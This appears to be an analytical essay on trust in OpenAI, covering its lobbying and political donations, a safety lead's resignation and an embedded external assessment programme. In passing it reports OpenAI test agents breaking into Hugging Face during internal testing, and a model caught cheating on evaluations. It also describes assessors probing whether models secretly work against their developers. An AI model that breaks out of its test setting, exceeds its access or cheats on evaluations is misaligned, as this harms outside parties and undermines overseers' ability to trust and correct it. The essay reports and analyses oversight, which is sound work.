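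The agenda also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal law is in place. Whether this would help or harm the public depends on what the federal law requires. If Congress required yearly audits, developers nationwide would face the rule that Illinois has now. If it required only a published safety policy and cancelled the Illinois audits, there would be less checking than before. OpenAI says the federal framework should build on the state laws and direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set up a system of independent assessment. A better test of its position would be whether it opposed a bill that overrode the state laws without meeting those conditions.

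By September OpenAI was asking for more regulation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acts. Yildirim reports that OpenAI was also backing two bipartisan bills that would require audits of AI laboratories. In 2025 Adler had doubted that the company would ever support a federal version of rules like SB 1047's. These positions are evidence that he was too pessimistic, but only limited evidence, because a company risks little by endorsing a bill until it has a real chance of passing.

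Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, made these positions harder to believe. He and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections. The fund campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI, including Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature and lost his congressional primary. OpenAI was endorsing that law while Brockman paid for a campaign against its sponsor.

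*Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the agenda, said that Brockman was acting in a personal capacity and that the company had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate. OpenAI asked people to judge its views by "what we say and do publicly". The law does distinguish between personal and company donations, and several OpenAI employees also donated personally, giving a rival fund more than $200,000 in total. But legislators deciding whether to support an AI bill have to consider who might pay for advertisements against them, even if the donor is acting in a personal capacity.

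The New York Times reported on 30 September that Brockman would not pay the second half of the $50 million. In a June staff message quoted by Yildirim, he wrote that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". That wording leaves him free to donate again, and the fund had already received $25 million, more than a hundred times what the employees gave to its rival.

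Lehane's department, Global Affairs, published the June agenda, and the statement about Brockman names only "OpenAI" as its author. Jones (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* that in January Lehane had also sent proposals to midterm candidates, including free access to basic AI tools and a national tracker of productivity gains. Many legislators therefore know OpenAI's policy work mainly through the company's advocates. If they distrust the advocates, they may also distrust a careful paper from the company's researchers, who had no part in the lobbying.

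### Robinson's resignation

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft its preparedness framework, which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

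Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes Robinson's objection to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. He thought this had become too dangerous because the failures grow with the models' abilities, which were advancing faster than anyone's understanding of how to keep models aligned with human goals. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

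He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) explains that this means layers of backup and slow planning, so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. According to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), he sees the problem as the company's culture, which a new rule would not fix.

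Culture matters so much to a system of backups because rushed staff can neglect every backup at once. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 times, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if the staff are so rushed in one launch out of 200 that they neglect all three, the chance of total failure is at least 1 in 200, and adding a fourth safeguard that the same rushed people look after will hardly reduce it.

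The comparison with nuclear power is weak because engineers understand fairly well how a reactor can fail, and so know what the backups have to prevent, while AI developers often discover a failure only when a model is in use. This is the best argument for releasing models gradually. Robinson would presumably answer that companies should do more of the research first, since he also asked them to put safety expertise and research ahead of building more capable systems.

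OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which was a good example of holding one back. Canceling a launch protects customers, but it could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

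Robinson oversaw the 12 safety reports and did not think the company was careful enough, so his resignation is a reason to doubt that a good report means the company was careful. It is a poor reason to think the reports were false, because he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and a report can accurately describe a launch that the company handled carelessly.

Robinson's exit also shows how trust can depend on one person. J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology and society at Cornell University, described him as one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he knew. Matias (2026) wrote that when such a person decides a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside", others need to notice and act. Someone who had never heard of Robinson would have less reason to be persuaded by his exit. Matias may also have had some confidence in OpenAI because Robinson worked there, and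 if so, the company lost that confidence when he left.

### How much the 2024 departures contributed

Several events damaged trust in OpenAI within three years, and the order in which they happened helps to separate them.

| Event | Clearest effect on outsiders | Part played by the departed policy researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Board crisis, November 2023 | Lasting doubts about Altman's candour, which lawyers used at the 2026 trial | Small |
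| Exit papers, May 2024 | Questions from Congress about whether staff could speak | Large, because Kokotajlo refused to sign |
| Restructuring plan, 2025 | Opposition from charities, experts and former staff | Moderate: they were half of the twelve behind the brief |
| Brockman's donations, 2025 to 2026 | Campaign staff urged Democrats to refuse the fund's money | None apparent |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Demands for outside access to the company | None apparent |

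Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI in July and August 2024, within three months of Vox's report on the exit agreements and more than eight months after the board crisis. They asked about the agreements, so the dispute that Kokotajlo had made public clearly prompted much of their concern. They were worried about how OpenAI treated people who left, and did not ask who would now do the policy research.

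Once outsiders knew that many former staff had promised in their exit papers not to criticise OpenAI, they could no longer take a lack of criticism as a sign that its policy research was sound.

Technical staff caused some of the changes that people associate with the departures as a whole. In summer 2024, Altman promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to OpenAI's next major model and repeated a pledge to spend at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources on safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Jan Leike, who had led alignment research, had accused the company of breaking that pledge. The new version was easier to keep because OpenAI could count safety work anywhere in the company, whereas the original had promised the computing power to one team.

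The causes overlap, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Kokotajlo said that the removal of three directors in the board crisis helped him decide to leave. If he would otherwise have stayed, the crisis as well as his resignation contributed to the letters from Congress. OpenAI's test agents would have broken into Hugging Face in 2026 even if Kokotajlo had been unknown to the public, and the break-in alone gave outsiders a strong reason to ask for access.

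### Embedded assessors

OpenAI had argued for outside testing before the break-in. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that such tests confirm the company's safety claims, guard against blind spots and help to build trust. Until then, independent evaluators had mostly tested models from outside the company, shortly before release. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let such evaluators work inside its own company, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access".

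Nine days later GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* set out what such a programme would need. Many of the risks depend on how a company uses and controls its models internally, which outsiders cannot see. The paper recommends that assessments run continuously, and that assessors publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear way to take a dispute to someone senior. It proposes starting with how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

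OpenAI published its own four areas and seven principles for assessors the next day. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that executives ignored a warning, because extra time cannot fix that.

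OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations. The table draws on their own statements and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
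| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

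Several researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in the autumn, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because it was voluntary and the partners are credible, but agreed that it does not keep Altman's promise.

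Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, may ask it to cut confidential passages, and can stop it from publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses. The last restriction is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing. However, Transluce will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of its report.

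Apollo's terms restrict what employees can tell it. If someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An engineer with a private worry is unlikely to come forward under that rule, especially weeks after the company dismissed colleagues over their dealings with outside groups. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if it confirms the point independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for a point, Apollo can report the refusal.

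Such restrictions did not always hide bad news in earlier outside assessments. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post about GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR still reported in it that it had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers had to trust them because they could not check them against that evidence.

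The value of a clean report depends on how likely the assessor was to find a problem. Suppose a reader thinks a company's safety claim is 70 per cent likely to be true, and an assessor with wide access would expose a false claim 60 per cent of the time and never reject a true one. A clean report should then raise the reader's confidence to about 85 per cent. If narrow access cuts the chance of exposing a false claim to 15 per cent, a clean report should raise the reader's confidence only to about 73 per cent.

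Outside checking can therefore replace some of the trust that people once placed in OpenAI's staff, if assessors have good enough access, but it cannot replace the staff themselves. Von Arx wanted to interview employees because they tell an assessor what she has missed, which they can do only if the company still employs people who look for awkward problems. An assessor with six weeks and an agreed list of questions is unlikely to propose a study of digital sentience, for example.

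The four organisations will also examine models and safeguards, but this excludes most of the work Brundage's teams did. None of them is assigned to check OpenAI's research on jobs or its advice to legislators. OpenAI could invite an outside economist on terms like Transluce's, with access to the records behind its ChatGPT studies and the right to report every request the company refused.
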